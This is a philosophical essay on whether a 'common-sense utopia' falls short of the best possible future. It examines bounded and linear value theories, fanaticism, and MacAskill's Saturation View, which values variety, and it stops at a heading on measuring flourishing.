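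Most people would probably prefer a guaranteed common-sense utopia to a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. If they are right, the common-sense utopia has a value above 0.1. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill say they share this intuition but conclude that it is mistaken.

They call a moral view "easygoing" if many different futures are mostly great by its standards, and "fussy" if very few are (say, under 1% of the futures that could come about without anybody deliberately aiming at the best). A future with only a tiny fraction of the best possible value could still be wonderful for those who live in it. And even if a fussy view is right, people might still reach a mostly great future by aiming for it, just as engineers regularly build aeroplanes although very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies.

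### One serious flaw

Moorhouse and MacAskill begin their case by pointing out that since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment, and that often even the victims didn't see these as wrong. People today may also be overlooking great wrongs. They raise tens of billions of animals a year in misery, which might cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. Opponents of abortion see a catastrophe in more than 70 million abortions a year, socialists see one in the exploitation of workers, and devout believers may see one in most of the world following the wrong faith. They can't all be right, but each group thinks the world has lost much of its potential value through something that many others consider normal.

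Abundance wouldn't necessarily prevent such mistakes, and people might be perfectly content in a society that made them. A rich and free society might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. It might run billions of happy digital minds for a few minutes each. On a critical-level view, that would make the world worse if such short lives fell below the threshold. Or it might give too little weight to later generations. If it discounted the future by 2% a year, a good life 150 years away would count about a twentieth as much as the same life today.

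To show how one flaw could spoil a future, Moorhouse and MacAskill use a simple model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. With five factors,

*V* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ × *x*₃ × *x*₄ × *x*₅,

where each *x* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on the others. The average factor is 0.5, but the average value of the future is only 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures score below 0.034. Only one in a thousand scores above about 0.48, and if that score stands for a best feasible future, then just 1.5% of futures get even halfway there. In another of their examples, a future scores between 0.87 and 0.99 on five factors and 0.03 on a sixth. The average of the six is 0.78 and the product is 0.02.

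They compare this with a person who has good health, money and friends but also severe depression. Her life may be closer to an average one than to the best, even though only one thing is wrong with it.

Most of the pessimism comes from how the model combines the five factors and the range it gives them. If the value of the future were the average of the factors, its expected value would be 0.5, and a complete failure on one factor would lower the value by at most 0.2. Multiplication is right for some pairs of factors, such as the number of people and how well each of them lives, but it is less convincing for others. A society with very little cultural diversity would be missing something, but its people's friendships would still have value. If each factor fell between 0.8 and 1, because a rich and peaceful society rarely does very badly at anything, the expected value would be 0.59 even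 with multiplication.

The factors probably aren't independent either. A society with honest public debate and a habit of correcting its mistakes would probably get many things right, while a dictator might get most of them wrong. If the five factors always rose and fell together, the average value would rise from 0.03 to about 0.17, and the share of futures that get at least halfway to the best would rise from 1.5% to 13%. The model also can't represent futures worse than extinction. Allowing negative factors would create a new problem, because two terrible flaws would multiply to a positive value and the future would count as good.

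Moorhouse and MacAskill call it a toy model, and their more systematic argument doesn't rely on it. Low estimates of the future's value affect what they think people should do now. MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that if it does, the future will be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing the risk of extinction would then add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best future's value. Ensuring that the future is the best feasible one if humanity survives would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. He admits that how to do this is much less clear, so he ranks the two kinds of work about equally.

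In the discussion under *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a commenter objected that such work is less valuable if a great future is extremely fragile. If a hundred factors have to go right, fixing one of them may only raise the future's value from a ten-billionth of the best to a billionth. The commenter argued that far more is at stake in worlds where society tends to get things right by itself, and that the most useful work there is preventing whatever might stop it, such as a permanent dictatorship. One reply was that the problem is much smaller with five factors, and that people might be able to improve all of them together. That is fair, but if the factors can improve together, they aren't independent, and the chance of a mostly great future was already higher than the model suggested.

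### When value grows with resources

On a linear view such as the total view, its small size alone makes the common-sense utopia fall short. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that a civilisation from Earth could affect about 20 billion galaxies. An ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible, if nobody else put the other galaxies to good use. These galaxies contain about 10²² stars, so a society around one star would achieve about 10⁻²² of what was possible.

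Filling every galaxy with happy and free people might also fall short of the best possible future. On a linear view, each region of space adds its own value, whatever exists elsewhere. Some way of using a given amount of matter and energy must therefore be best, and the best future would repeat it wherever possible. This doesn't follow on the Saturation View, on which near-copies add less and less value. Moorhouse and MacAskill say the best arrangement might be a planet that lasts for ages, or a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. They also expect a few uses of resources to be far better than all the others.

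Their evidence for this is thin. They point out that a few people hold much of the world's wealth and that a few scientific papers receive most of the citations, but neither wealth nor citations are valuable in themselves. They quote Bertrand Russell, who said he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Fyodor Dostoevsky, who thought a few seconds of the bliss before an epileptic fit might be worth ten years of life. They suspect both men of exaggerating. In a survey by Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy (2023), more than half the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but people have no obvious way to measure such a ratio.

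They also argue from uncertainty. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain use of resources is a million times as good as ordinary ones. She should expect it to be at least 100,000 times as good on average, even though she thinks it probably isn't special. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on a possibility she considers unlikely.

### Why a ceiling on value doesn't settle the matter

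A defender of the common-sense utopia could reply that value has an upper limit. A hundred billion people living wonderfully might already be close to that limit, so that filling another galaxy would add very little. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most bounded views don't lead to this conclusion. They keep their argument general, but a simple function shows how it works:

*v*(*x*) = *x* / (1 + |*x*|).

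As *x* grows, *v* approaches 1 without reaching it, and as *x* falls below zero, *v* approaches −1.

If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, the value that other civilisations produce counts towards it. The universe may be infinite, and it probably contains a great many civilisations. Suppose they have already produced 1,000 units of value. If people on Earth add one unit, *v* rises by about a millionth, and a second unit raises it by 99.8% as much as the first. Twice the resources therefore add almost exactly twice the value, so the view is linear for practical purposes.

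To avoid this, the limit would have to apply only to the difference that humanity makes. But such a view can favour a plainly worse option. Suppose that distant civilisations are equally likely to have produced 0 or 10 units, and that humanity must choose between two policies. Policy A adds 16 units if the others have produced nothing and none if they have produced 10, so the universe ends up with either 16 or 10. Policy B adds 5 units in both cases, so the universe ends up with either 5 or 15. Each total is equally likely under its policy, and policy A is better because its higher total is 16 rather than 15 and its lower total is 10 rather than 5. Yet the view favours policy B, because applying *v* to humanity's contribution gives an average of 0.83 for policy B and 0.47 for policy A.

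Someone who accepts this drawback must still decide how to combine good things, such as flourishing lives, with bad things, such as lives of suffering. She could apply *v* to the goods and the bads separately and subtract the second result from the first, or she could subtract the bads from the goods and apply *v* to the difference. With 10 units of goods and 1 of bads, the separate method gives 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41, while the joint method gives *v*(9) = 0.90. In the table, one unit of goods represents the common-sense utopia, ignoring the little suffering it contains.

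| Future | Counted separately | Counted jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units of goods, 1 of bads | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| 5 units of goods, no bads | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Common-sense utopia around one star | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10²² stars, with one star's worth of bads | Just under 0.50 | Almost 1 |

The last row explains Moorhouse and MacAskill's claim that a civilisation could settle all 10²² stars, use only one part in 10²² of its resources badly, and still not be mostly great. If the common-sense utopia is halfway to the upper limit, and bads count as much as goods, then one star's worth of bads is halfway to the lower limit. They compare this misuse with the whole world today spending less than a ten-millionth of a cent on bad things. Anyone who counts goods and bads separately is therefore very fussy about suffering, though not about size.

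This result is a weaker objection to the good-life vision than it seems. Suppose the common-sense utopia uses a thousandth of its resources badly. If its goods and bads are counted separately, it still scores just under 0.50. If the same society spread to 10²² stars without becoming any better, both its goods and its bads would nearly reach their limits, and its score would fall almost to zero. So on this view a society should stay small until it has nearly eliminated suffering, which supporters of a good life for everyone might be happy to accept.

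The result also depends on what counts as one bad thing. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* found separate counting implausible partly because the unit could be a moment, a life or a galaxy. If the unit is a moment, every headache counts against the future. If it is a whole life, a civilisation where everyone has occasional headaches but lives well overall contains no bad things, and that is already the goal of the good-life vision.

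Joint counting supports the idea that a mostly great future is easy to reach, since even a future with a lot of suffering can score close to 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that a tiny change can then make an enormous difference. For example, a future could contain a million galaxies of suffering and enough galaxies of happiness to balance them exactly. Its total value would be zero, no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around one star would make the whole future as good as that utopia alone.

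The same commenter suggested multiplying people's average wellbeing by a function of their number that levels off as the population grows. One more happy star would then hardly change the average, so the sudden jump disappears. This is the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's variable-value view with a change to how it treats unhappy worlds. The reply was that this view avoids the jump but still has to apply only to the difference humanity makes, and that it probably makes near-term extinction look attractive.

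That last problem affects many bounded views. If bads have no lower limit, a 1-in-1,000 chance of a future worth −10,000 contributes −10 to the expected value of survival. No future can be worth more than 1, so survival has a negative expected value. A lower limit would prevent this, but it has a strange consequence. In a world with 1,000 units of suffering and nothing good, *v* is already −0.999. With separate counting, another million units of suffering would lower it by less than 0.001, so a very small amount of happiness would make up for them.

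### Torment and tiny chances

Linear views have serious problems too. One is the Very Repugnant Conclusion, that enough happiness elsewhere can make up for any amount of torment. MacAskill estimates that bads should get four to ten times as much weight as goods. Even at ten times the weight, a linear view ranks a future with 18.4 billion galaxies of bliss and 1.6 billion galaxies of torment above the common-sense utopia, by about 2.4 billion galaxies' worth of value. Many people would see this as a reason to reject the linear view.

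Counting goods and bads jointly under a ceiling doesn't avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion, because *v* always rises when goods minus bads rises, so when nothing is uncertain it ranks futures in the same order as the linear view. Counting them separately does avoid it. A future with one star's worth of torment loses 0.5 and always gains less than 1 from its happiness, so it can't be better than a common-sense utopia with no bads. Someone who wants value to have a ceiling and rejects the Very Repugnant Conclusion therefore has good reason to count separately.

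The other problem is fanaticism, the willingness to give up something excellent for a tiny chance of something enormous. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that offers a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. On a linear view, the gamble is worth about 10⁻⁵ and the utopia about 10⁻²², so the gamble is roughly 100 million billion times as good. Accepting this ranking doesn't commit anyone to taking the gamble, but they admit that the ranking itself seems wrong.

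The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown how hard fanaticism is to avoid. Suppose a society is certain to get something good, and is offered instead a 99% chance of something ten times as good. Accepting seems reasonable. So does accepting a 1% smaller chance of a prize ten times larger again, and so on. After about 1,150 such steps, the chance of getting anything has fallen to 0.001%. Anyone who prefers the original certain good to this final gamble must either refuse one of the steps, and so pass up an immense gain to avoid a very small extra risk, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. After that many steps, the prize would be far larger than anything the reachable universe could supply, so the puzzle is mainly about principles. But fanaticism alone can't settle the choice between linear and bounded views, because the alternatives are also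 hard to accept.

### Dividing confidence between theories

Nobody should be certain which of these views is true. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who divides her confidence equally among three views, an unbounded one that values the common-sense utopia at 0.0001 and two bounded ones that each value it at 0.8. The average is about 0.53, so a guaranteed common-sense utopia is slightly better than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

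That average assumes the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views, just because each view puts extinction at 0 and the best future at 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is a mistake. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. If the gap always has the same weight, anyone judging a project of a fixed size should then have cut the unbounded view's influence to less than a billionth of what it had been, only because there was more to gain.

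They compare three ways of averaging on two options. The cautious option offers a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The bold option offers a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

- If the gap between extinction and the best future has the same weight on every view, the cautious option is much better, and the bold one is far worse than extinction.
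- If every view has the same typical spread between good and bad outcomes, the two options are close and the cautious one is slightly ahead.
- If they match the views in pairs, by finding outcomes whose value each pair seems to agree on, the bold option is far better.

Moorhouse and MacAskill favour the second and third methods, and conclude that unbounded views should probably have more influence when all the options are better than extinction. They don't claim much certainty. Methods that disagree this widely are a poor basis for telling a society to give up a good future for a chance at a better one. Giving a theory more influence because more is at stake if it is true is also somewhat fanatical.

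### Whose loss it would be

The people in the common-sense utopia would be no worse off if they never settled another star. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that most people wouldn't want a larger society for its own sake. Forgoing the 10³⁸ lives in Bostrom's estimate would in some sense be a loss to the universe, but not to anyone who ever exists.

Bostrom discusses a form of utilitarianism on which people's obligations are mainly to those who exist or will exist. On that view, extinction is bad because of what it does to actual people. When he wrote, it would have taken an average of about 40 years from each of six billion lives, a terrible harm but one comparable to those of poverty and disease. Space might still matter a great deal to people now alive if medicine could keep them alive long enough to reach it. They might use its resources to expand their minds and live for billions of years.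 Someone who gave this even a 1% chance would have reason to hurry, since more people die of old age with every year of delay. The view therefore recommends balancing speed and safety, whereas a supporter of the total view should always choose safety.

If we care only about particular people, we struggle to explain why it matters whether a policy leads to misery or happiness in 300 years, though it obviously does. Almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so two policies will eventually produce entirely different populations. Nobody in the miserable future would have existed under the other policy, so it is hard to say who has been wronged.

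The good-life vision can avoid this by asking that everyone who exists should live well, whoever they turn out to be, and leaving open the size of the population. That seems to be what most of its supporters believe. But it is difficult to be neutral about how many people exist. Suppose a society can stay as it is, add a million people with good lives, or add the same million with even better lives. If adding people never makes an outcome better or worse, both additions seem exactly as good as staying the same, and so as good as each other. But the second addition is clearly better for those million people.

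### Futures that nobody can rank

One possible solution is to say that adding the million people and leaving them out are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't exactly equally good. People often judge ordinary choices this way. A woman may be unable to rank a career as a judge against one as a cellist, and a slightly higher salary for the judge wouldn't settle it. If the careers were exactly equal, any improvement to one would make it the better choice.

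The gamble scale requires completeness, meaning that any two options can be compared, so it doesn't allow for incomparability. Someone might think the common-sense utopia is better than a gamble with a 20% chance of the best future and worse than one with an 80% chance, but be unable to rank it against any gamble in between. Its value would then be a range from 0.2 to 0.8, and there would be no answer to whether it counts as mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill call completeness a very substantive assumption and leave the alternatives for later work. They mention a proof by the philosopher Erik Carlson that, even with some incomplete rankings, people can say how many times better one thing is than another.

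This could support the good-life vision, because if a quiet society of a hundred billion people and a galaxy full of redesigned minds are incomparable, the first doesn't fall short of the second. But incomparability is most convincing when two futures differ in kind. It would be strange to say that a future can't be compared with another in which the same people all live better, so Carlsmith's claim that individual lives could be far richer still counts against the good-life vision. It's also not obvious why adding a second planet of people who live just as well as those on the first wouldn't make the world better.

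## Variety as a limit on maximising

Adding a second planet of flourishing people seems to make the world better, but people may hesitate to say so if everyone on it is an exact copy of someone on the first. The total view counts a copy's wellbeing the same as anyone else's, so the best future on this view could consist of one very efficient mind, copied until the resources ran out. MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft based on his work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, proposes a theory of value meant to solve it.

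### Variety and Homogeneity

MacAskill compares two worlds with the same vast number of people. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, the best lives are only modestly better than the worst, and hardly anyone is much like anyone else. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety and lives exactly the same life. He thinks Variety is better. Nearly all prominent axiologies disagree, because they accept two principles:

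- **Pareto.** If two worlds contain the same people, nobody is worse off in one of them than in the other, and somebody is better off, then that world is better.
- **Anonymity.** If two worlds contain the same number of people at each level of wellbeing, they are equally good.

Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that Variety contains three people with wellbeing of 90, 95 and 100.

1. Raise everyone to 100 while keeping them as different from each other as before. By Pareto, this new world, which MacAskill calls Variety*, is better than Variety.
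2. Homogeneity contains three copies of the best-off person, so everyone there is at 100 too. By Anonymity, it is exactly as good as Variety*.
3. So Homogeneity is better than Variety.

The argument doesn't depend on adding up wellbeing, so taking an average or subtracting a threshold doesn't avoid its conclusion. Nor does giving weight to equality, because Homogeneity is perfectly equal. An axiology based only on levels of wellbeing must either rank Homogeneity higher or leave the two worlds unranked.

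MacAskill later published responses to comments, also titled *The Saturation View*, in which one reader doubted that copies could live so well. The reader argued that if relationships make a life better, and a friendship with your own clone is worth less than one with somebody different, then the people in Homogeneity would be badly off. A maximiser would have to copy whole communities instead, and the reader didn't find an endless series of upgraded Earths obviously worse than a more varied universe. Copying communities is less bleak than copying individuals, but the same derivation favours it if we replace people with communities of equal size.

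### Whether variety matters in itself

A civilisation could produce a moment of love or insight so wonderful that you would give up years of ordinary happiness for it, but never do so because another moment is very slightly better and takes no more resources. MacAskill thinks the world would then have lost something tremendous. He also argues that few people with an extraordinarily long life ahead of them would choose to relive their single best experience forever, even if they could never get bored. Chappell argues in *Value Holism* that how much a good such as having a child adds to a life may depend on whether the person has already had a similar good. MacAskill suggests that if variety improves one life, it may also improve a world. He appeals to the idea that an impartial person judges a world by asking how good it would be to live through every life in it.

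His third argument is that many goods seem to have special value the first time anyone brings them about. Michelangelo's *David* is worth more than any of its replicas, and the first journey to the South Pole was a greater achievement than the thousdandth. His last argument is that an axiology that values variety can avoid several of the total view's worst conclusions, though this argument helps only if the axiology works.

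The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel had made a separate case two months earlier. In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), he asks what we would hope for on a planet on the far side of the galaxy that we will never see. He expects readers to prefer life to bare rock, reefs and rainforests to microbes, and a planet where some creatures make art and jokes to one where none do. He also expects them to hope that these creatures disagree about beauty and ethics. The planet is too far away for its diversity to benefit us, but its inhabitants may have better lives among interesting neighbours. Schwitzgebel says he doesn't value diversity because of those benefits, and admits that he has stated his view vividly without arguing for it.

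Two explanations could account for all these intuitions even if variety had no value of its own. Variety helps people explore and learn, and it hedges against error, since a civilisation that doesn't know which lives are best will probably get some of them right if it creates many kinds. MacAskill accepts both points but says that Variety still seems better to him after he allows for them. In the forum thread under MacAskill's *The Saturation View* (2026), Paolo Lammens replied that people can't make that allowance. He argued that nobody has ever had an experience that stayed blissful through endless repetition, so people who try to imagine one also imagine the boredom they would ordinarily feel. They then count the boredom twice, because the stated levels of wellbeing already include it. MacAskill accepts that his view probably won't persuade readers who think Homogeneity is the best possible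 future.

### Better for nobody

Elliott Thornley, another commenter, objected that a change from Homogeneity to Variety makes particular people worse off and benefits no one. *The Reified Referent*, a later forum post, develops this objection with an example of a woman and a man in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, she has a foot massage and he eats a wonderful meal. In the other, both eat the meal. All these experiences are equally good, so neither person has any reason to prefer one world, yet the Saturation View favours the one with the massage. The post proposes that we should be able to restate any claim about value in terms of what some being feels. This test is demanding because it implies that truth has no value of its own, and neither does the contact with reality that many people give as their reason for refusing Nozick's experience machine.

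MacAskill answers that the claim is about the pattern of value in the world, and that anyone who thinks art, knowledge or the natural environment matters apart from its effects on wellbeing also has to reject a strict Pareto principle. He adds that someone who chooses a varied life makes some moments of it less good than they could have been, yet nobody can complain on behalf of those moments. The first answer is sound, but the second is less convincing, because a person who chooses a varied life lives all of it, whereas nobody lives all the lives in Variety. MacAskill suggests that, morally speaking, perhaps we are all living one life.

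A commenter on *The Reified Referent* gave a defence that doesn't depend on a taste for variety. If two experiences are identical in every detail, you couldn't tell from within either one which you are having, so it is hard to say who gains when someone adds a copy. Changing one pixel in the copy's field of vision shouldn't suddenly give it full value, and it seems more natural for its value to grow as the differences grow. MacAskill takes the milder view that a second copy of a blissful life adds almost as much as the first, and that copies lose their value only when there are a great many.

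### How the Saturation View works

MacAskill replaces the sum of wellbeing with a kind of map. Each point *s* on it is a type of experience, such as a particular kind of awe or cosiness, and similar types lie close together. An experience's level of wellbeing is not part of its type. When somebody has a good experience, its wellbeing adds intensity at its own point on the map and at points nearby. A function φ then converts the intensity at each point into what he calls illumination. It rises with every addition, but ever more slowly, and it never exceeds 1. The value of a world is

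*V* = ∫ *C*(*s*) φ(*I*⁺(*s*)) d*s* − ∫ *C*(*s*) φ(*I*⁻(*s*)) d*s*,

where *I*⁺(*s*) and *I*⁻(*s*) are the intensities from good and bad experiences, and *C*(*s*) sets how much value is available at that point. The integrals add up the results across the map. Since *C* has a finite total, so does the value of any world.

The draft's toy example has nine types in a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells hold strongly good or bad experiences, and the centre holds very mild ones. An outer experience spreads its wellbeing equally over its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. A mild experience affects only the centre. The function is φ(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1). MacAskill imagines two red experiences at +3 and +5, a purple one at +6 and a turquoise one at −4. With red and turquoise in corners and purple in the middle of a side next to red, the steps are:

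1. Red's total of 8 covers four cells, with 2 in each.
2. Purple's 6 covers six cells, with 1 in each. Four of these are the red cells, so four cells now have an intensity of 3 and two have an intensity of 1.
3. Turquoise's −4 gives four cells a negative intensity of 1.
4. The value is 4 × φ(3) + 2 × φ(1) − 4 × φ(1) = 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.5 = 2.

On the total view, the value is the sum of the four numbers, 10, and 8 more units of wellbeing would be equally valuable anywhere. On the Saturation View, another 8 units of red would raise the value by only 0.33, while 8 units in the corner diagonally opposite red would raise it by 1.67, five times as much. In this example, the value of a monoculture always stays below 6, because no type touches more than six cells, but the value of a varied world can approach 9.

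MacAskill thinks that a realistic map would need at least trillions of trillions of cells and that each experience would reach only a tiny part of it. A monoculture would then do far worse than it does on the small grid. He leans towards mapping experiences instead of whole lives. With a map of lives, a society might have to help a man with a very unusual life before a worse-off man with an ordinary one, even if the worse-off man would gain more.

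### Repugnant trade-offs and tiny chances

The total view prefers a large enough population with lives barely worth living to a smaller one with very good lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and showed that it is hard to avoid even on other views. The argument starts with a million people whose wellbeing is 100. Making them all slightly better off and adding a billion people at 1 hardly seems to make things worse. Sharing the wellbeing equally and raising the average a little, so that everyone is at about 1.2, then seems an improvement, but it leaves everyone with a life barely worth living.

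The Saturation View allows steps like these as long as the types of experience stay the same. MacAskill argues that they can't stay the same throughout, because some types have no barely pleasant version. A person can be very mildly pleased by a bike ride, but not by a great creative insight. When the original million drop to 1.2, they lose the experiences that lit up most of the map. In the toy example, barely pleasant experiences can light only the centre cell, so they never add more than 1, however many people have them. That isn't enough to outweigh unlimited torment in one corner, which subtracts nearly 4, so the view also avoids the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Varied bliss can outweigh that torment. A world with all nine cells brightly lit would still be worth about 5 after subtracting the torment, however many people endured it.

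The ceiling on value also rules out fanaticism. In the toy example, no future is worth more than 9, so a society that could have a future worth 6 for certain should refuse any gamble between a better future and nothing unless the chance of the better future is above two-thirds. Every bounded view has this advantage, but the Saturation View also gives a reason for the ceiling. At some point in Beckstead and Thomas's series of gambles, a civilisation could multiply its wellbeing by ten only by making near-copies of experiences that already exist in abundance, so it would be sensible to refuse further gambles there.

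### A map made to fit

MacAskill chose much of this structure because it gives the results he wants. He says readers should treat the types, distances and sizes "just as mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want", at least for now. For example, he avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by assuming that barely pleasant experiences can light only a limited part of the map. In the forum thread, Lammens called this wishful thinking and said there might well be more varieties of barely good lives than of excellent ones.

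The draft's first defence is its point about creative insight, which is plausible for single experiences. Its second is that the map records only variety worth having, which is itself a moral judgement. On this view, the repugnance of a world of muzak and potatoes shows that the variety in that world isn't worth much. This is a legitimate way to build a consistent theory, but if the map is designed to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, avoiding it isn't independent evidence that the map is right.

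The view also doesn't fully escape the repugnant conclusion. Parfit described "rollercoaster lives", in which great joy and great agony almost cancel out. Because the view counts experiences, enough people with such lives could cover the whole range of experiences, and their world could be better than a smaller one in which everyone thrives. MacAskill doesn't find this repugnant and is commissioning research on whether other people do. Anyone who thinks that happiness can't make up for agony will find it worse than the original repugnant conclusion.

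### When suffering saturates

The view has the most difficulty with bad experiences, where it faces the same choice as other bounded views. If the badness of suffering has no limit, the view leads to fanaticism again. If the badness levels off, as the value of happiness does, each new victim of a common kind of torment counts for less than the one before.

The toy example shows how much less additional victims of the same suffering count. Suppose a world contains only people suffering the turquoise torment, at −4 each. The first victim lowers the value of the world by 2. A thousand victims lower it by 3.996, and two thousand by 3.998. The second thousand people together therefore lower it by only 0.002, about a thousandth as much as the first person did. Adding a single mildly pleasant experience, worth 0.009, would raise the value by almost 0.009, which more than makes up for those thousand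 people. On these numbers, torturing another thousand people would improve the world if that were the only way to give somebody a moment of faint pleasure.

MacAskill calls this the cheap suffering problem and considers it part of the strongest argument against his view. He replies that any view with a lower limit on value has the same problem if it maximises expected value. Suppose you think it equally likely that the universe is empty or that it already contains an enormous amount of suffering. A policy would add one barely good life in the first case and a trillion lives of suffering in the second. If the existing suffering is great enough, every such view implies that the policy is worth adopting. He concludes that we have to accept fanaticism, cheap suffering or some other way of dealing with risk.

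That is a fair reply to someone who prefers a different bounded view, but it is less persuasive to someone who finds fanaticism easier to accept than the idea that a torture victim hardly matters because others have suffered the same way. As Tobias Häberli wrote in the forum thread, the torture is just as bad for the victim whether or not it has happened before. MacAskill could set the lower limit so low that further suffering would count for little only when the number of victims was astronomical, but he admits that the problem would remain in principle.

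Critics also asked whether variety makes suffering worse. MacAskill imagines a Diverse Hell, where each person endures a different torture, and a Uniform Hell, where everyone endures a copy of the worst one. He has a weak intuition that Diverse Hell is worse. A commenter called JKM rewrote his example of the wonderful moment with tortures in place of joys, and concluded that all that mattered was having less suffering. MacAskill replied that someone who agrees with JKM could treat all suffering as a single type. Variety would then make no difference, but further suffering would more often count for little, because each kind of suffering would reduce the weight of additional suffering of every other kind. For example, torture would count for less in a world with enough hunger.

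### Lives on the other side of the universe

On the total view, you can judge what to do here without knowing what happens in distant galaxies, but the Saturation View makes the value of a new life depend partly on how many similar lives exist elsewhere, including in the distant past. Tarsney himself, with Geruso and Spears, raised a similar objection to another theory in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (2023). They criticised a view that adds up the average wellbeing of each generation, partly because it makes the value of an extra life depend on other lives that seem irrelevant.

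The draft reduces this problem in two ways. First, each experience affects only a tiny area of the map, so ancient Egyptians or aliens matter only if their experiences were very like the new ones. Second, φ can stay almost straight until the number of similar experiences is huge. MacAskill gives a version that is still within one part in 10,000 of a straight line when it is halfway to its limit. In normal cases his view would then closely match the total view, much as Newton's physics is accurate enough at everyday speeds. Häberli replied that the argument against the total view also depends on enormous populations, so MacAskill can't dismiss such examples when they count against his own view.

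The straight section causes another problem. MacAskill suggests that it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to reach half the limit. A hundred billion identical people, as many as live at one time in the common-sense utopia, would then be well within the straight section. The view would rank them above a hundred billion varied people who were each slightly less happy, just as the total view does. If φ bends earlier, the view protects variety in a society of that size, but distant lives and the discounting of suffering become problems sooner.

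If the universe is infinite and varied enough, every possible experience has already happened infinitely often. Every kind of experience then already contributes as much value as it can, so nothing anyone does can add more. A reader raised this problem under MacAskill's responses, and the draft concedes that we may well live in such a universe. MacAskill leans towards a version of the view that uses infinitely small numbers, so that one more good life still makes such a universe very slightly better. People would then still have a reason to choose some actions over others, but everything they could do would be almost worthless compared with the whole.

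### Experiments in living

The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* agrees that the varied world is better but argues that MacAskill has the reason backwards. The institute, which supports technologists who build AI for human flourishing, holds that people need variety to come to have anything worth valuing. It draws on Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian educational reformer, who held that people need both freedom and a variety of situations to develop their abilities. John Stuart Mill, who used a passage from Humboldt as the epigraph to *On Liberty* (1859), thought that nobody could know in advance which way of life would suit a particular person. A society therefore has to let people try different ways of living and learn from what happens. Artisans, traders and families each know something about what is worth doing, and no planner could collect this knowledge because much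 of it exists only in practice.

The Cosmos Institute also cites Karl Popper's argument that we cannot know today what we will discover only tomorrow. A theorist who ranks futures has to guess what their inhabitants will value. The institute says that when one philosopher and his collaborators draw the map to match their own intuitions, the formula will give them the results they want.

The complaint about the map is fair, and MacAskill partly concedes it. The comparison with Popper's targets is weaker. Popper was attacking people who claimed to know where history was heading, while MacAskill is only saying which futures would be better if they happened. The institute makes the same kind of judgement when it says that some futures are much better than others.

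The institute faces a harder question once its experiments are over, because discovery is a reason to want variety only while there is something left to discover. Mill recognised this limit in *Of Individuality as One of the Elements of Well Being*, the third chapter of *On Liberty*. He called diversity a good "until mankind are much more capable" of recognising every side of the truth, and defended different experiments of living on the same grounds. If a superintelligent AI could work out which life was best, this argument for variety would no longer apply, just as Homogeneity became possible.

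Mill's chapter title also presents individuality as a part of wellbeing, not only as a way of learning about it. People differ too, so the best life for one may be a poor one for another, at least until engineers can remove the differences. The institute would reply that people create value by working out what to care about, so there is no finished answer for an AI to find in advance. This would give a lasting reason for variety, but the essay asserts the claim more than it argues for it.

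### Still a form of maximising

The Saturation View changes what a maximiser should aim for, but it still judges a future by how close it comes to the greatest achievable value. It is harder to satisfy than some of its rivals. MacAskill says that if the view is right, eutopia is a very narrow target. A future full of joyful and highly diverse people could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if they were all humans or their descendants, because much of the possible variety may lie in AIs and in minds unlike any that have existed. The common-sense utopia would again fall far short, this time because its people were too similar.

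The view can also favour a future in which some people live worse lives. In the comments, Vitalik worried that it would favour giving extra resources to one tycoon over a billion people with moderately good lives, because the world already had plenty of lives like theirs and none like his. MacAskill replied that making someone richer or happier doesn't in itself add variety, and that inequality is never an improvement when variety stays the same. But he accepts that an unequal world can be better if it is varied enough, whereas someone with a good-life vision would want to know how the billion people benefited.

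Even so, the two visions have more in common here than when the alternative is a galaxy of hedonium. Supporters of either vision would want many kinds of people and cultures, and would not risk a varied, flourishing world for a minuscule chance of something greater. MacAskill also describes how variety could serve people's own wishes. If everyone pursues the best life for themselves, they may all end up living in much the same way, even though each would have preferred a more varied world. They might then agree that different groups will live differently, as people agree to pay for a park that nobody would build alone.

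Such an agreement fits the good-life vision as long as people are free to refuse it. If people don't care about variety and freely settle into similar lives that they find excellent, a supporter of the good-life vision would have no complaint, but on the Saturation View most of the possible value of the future would be missing.

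## Measuring flourishing and setting targets that do not maximise

A society that wants everyone to live well needs some way to find out whether they do. Survey researchers can already measure this roughly. Governments, companies and AI developers may adopt these measures as targets, and people and machines that pursue a target often find ways to raise the number without improving anyone's life.

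### What the Global Flourishing Study measures

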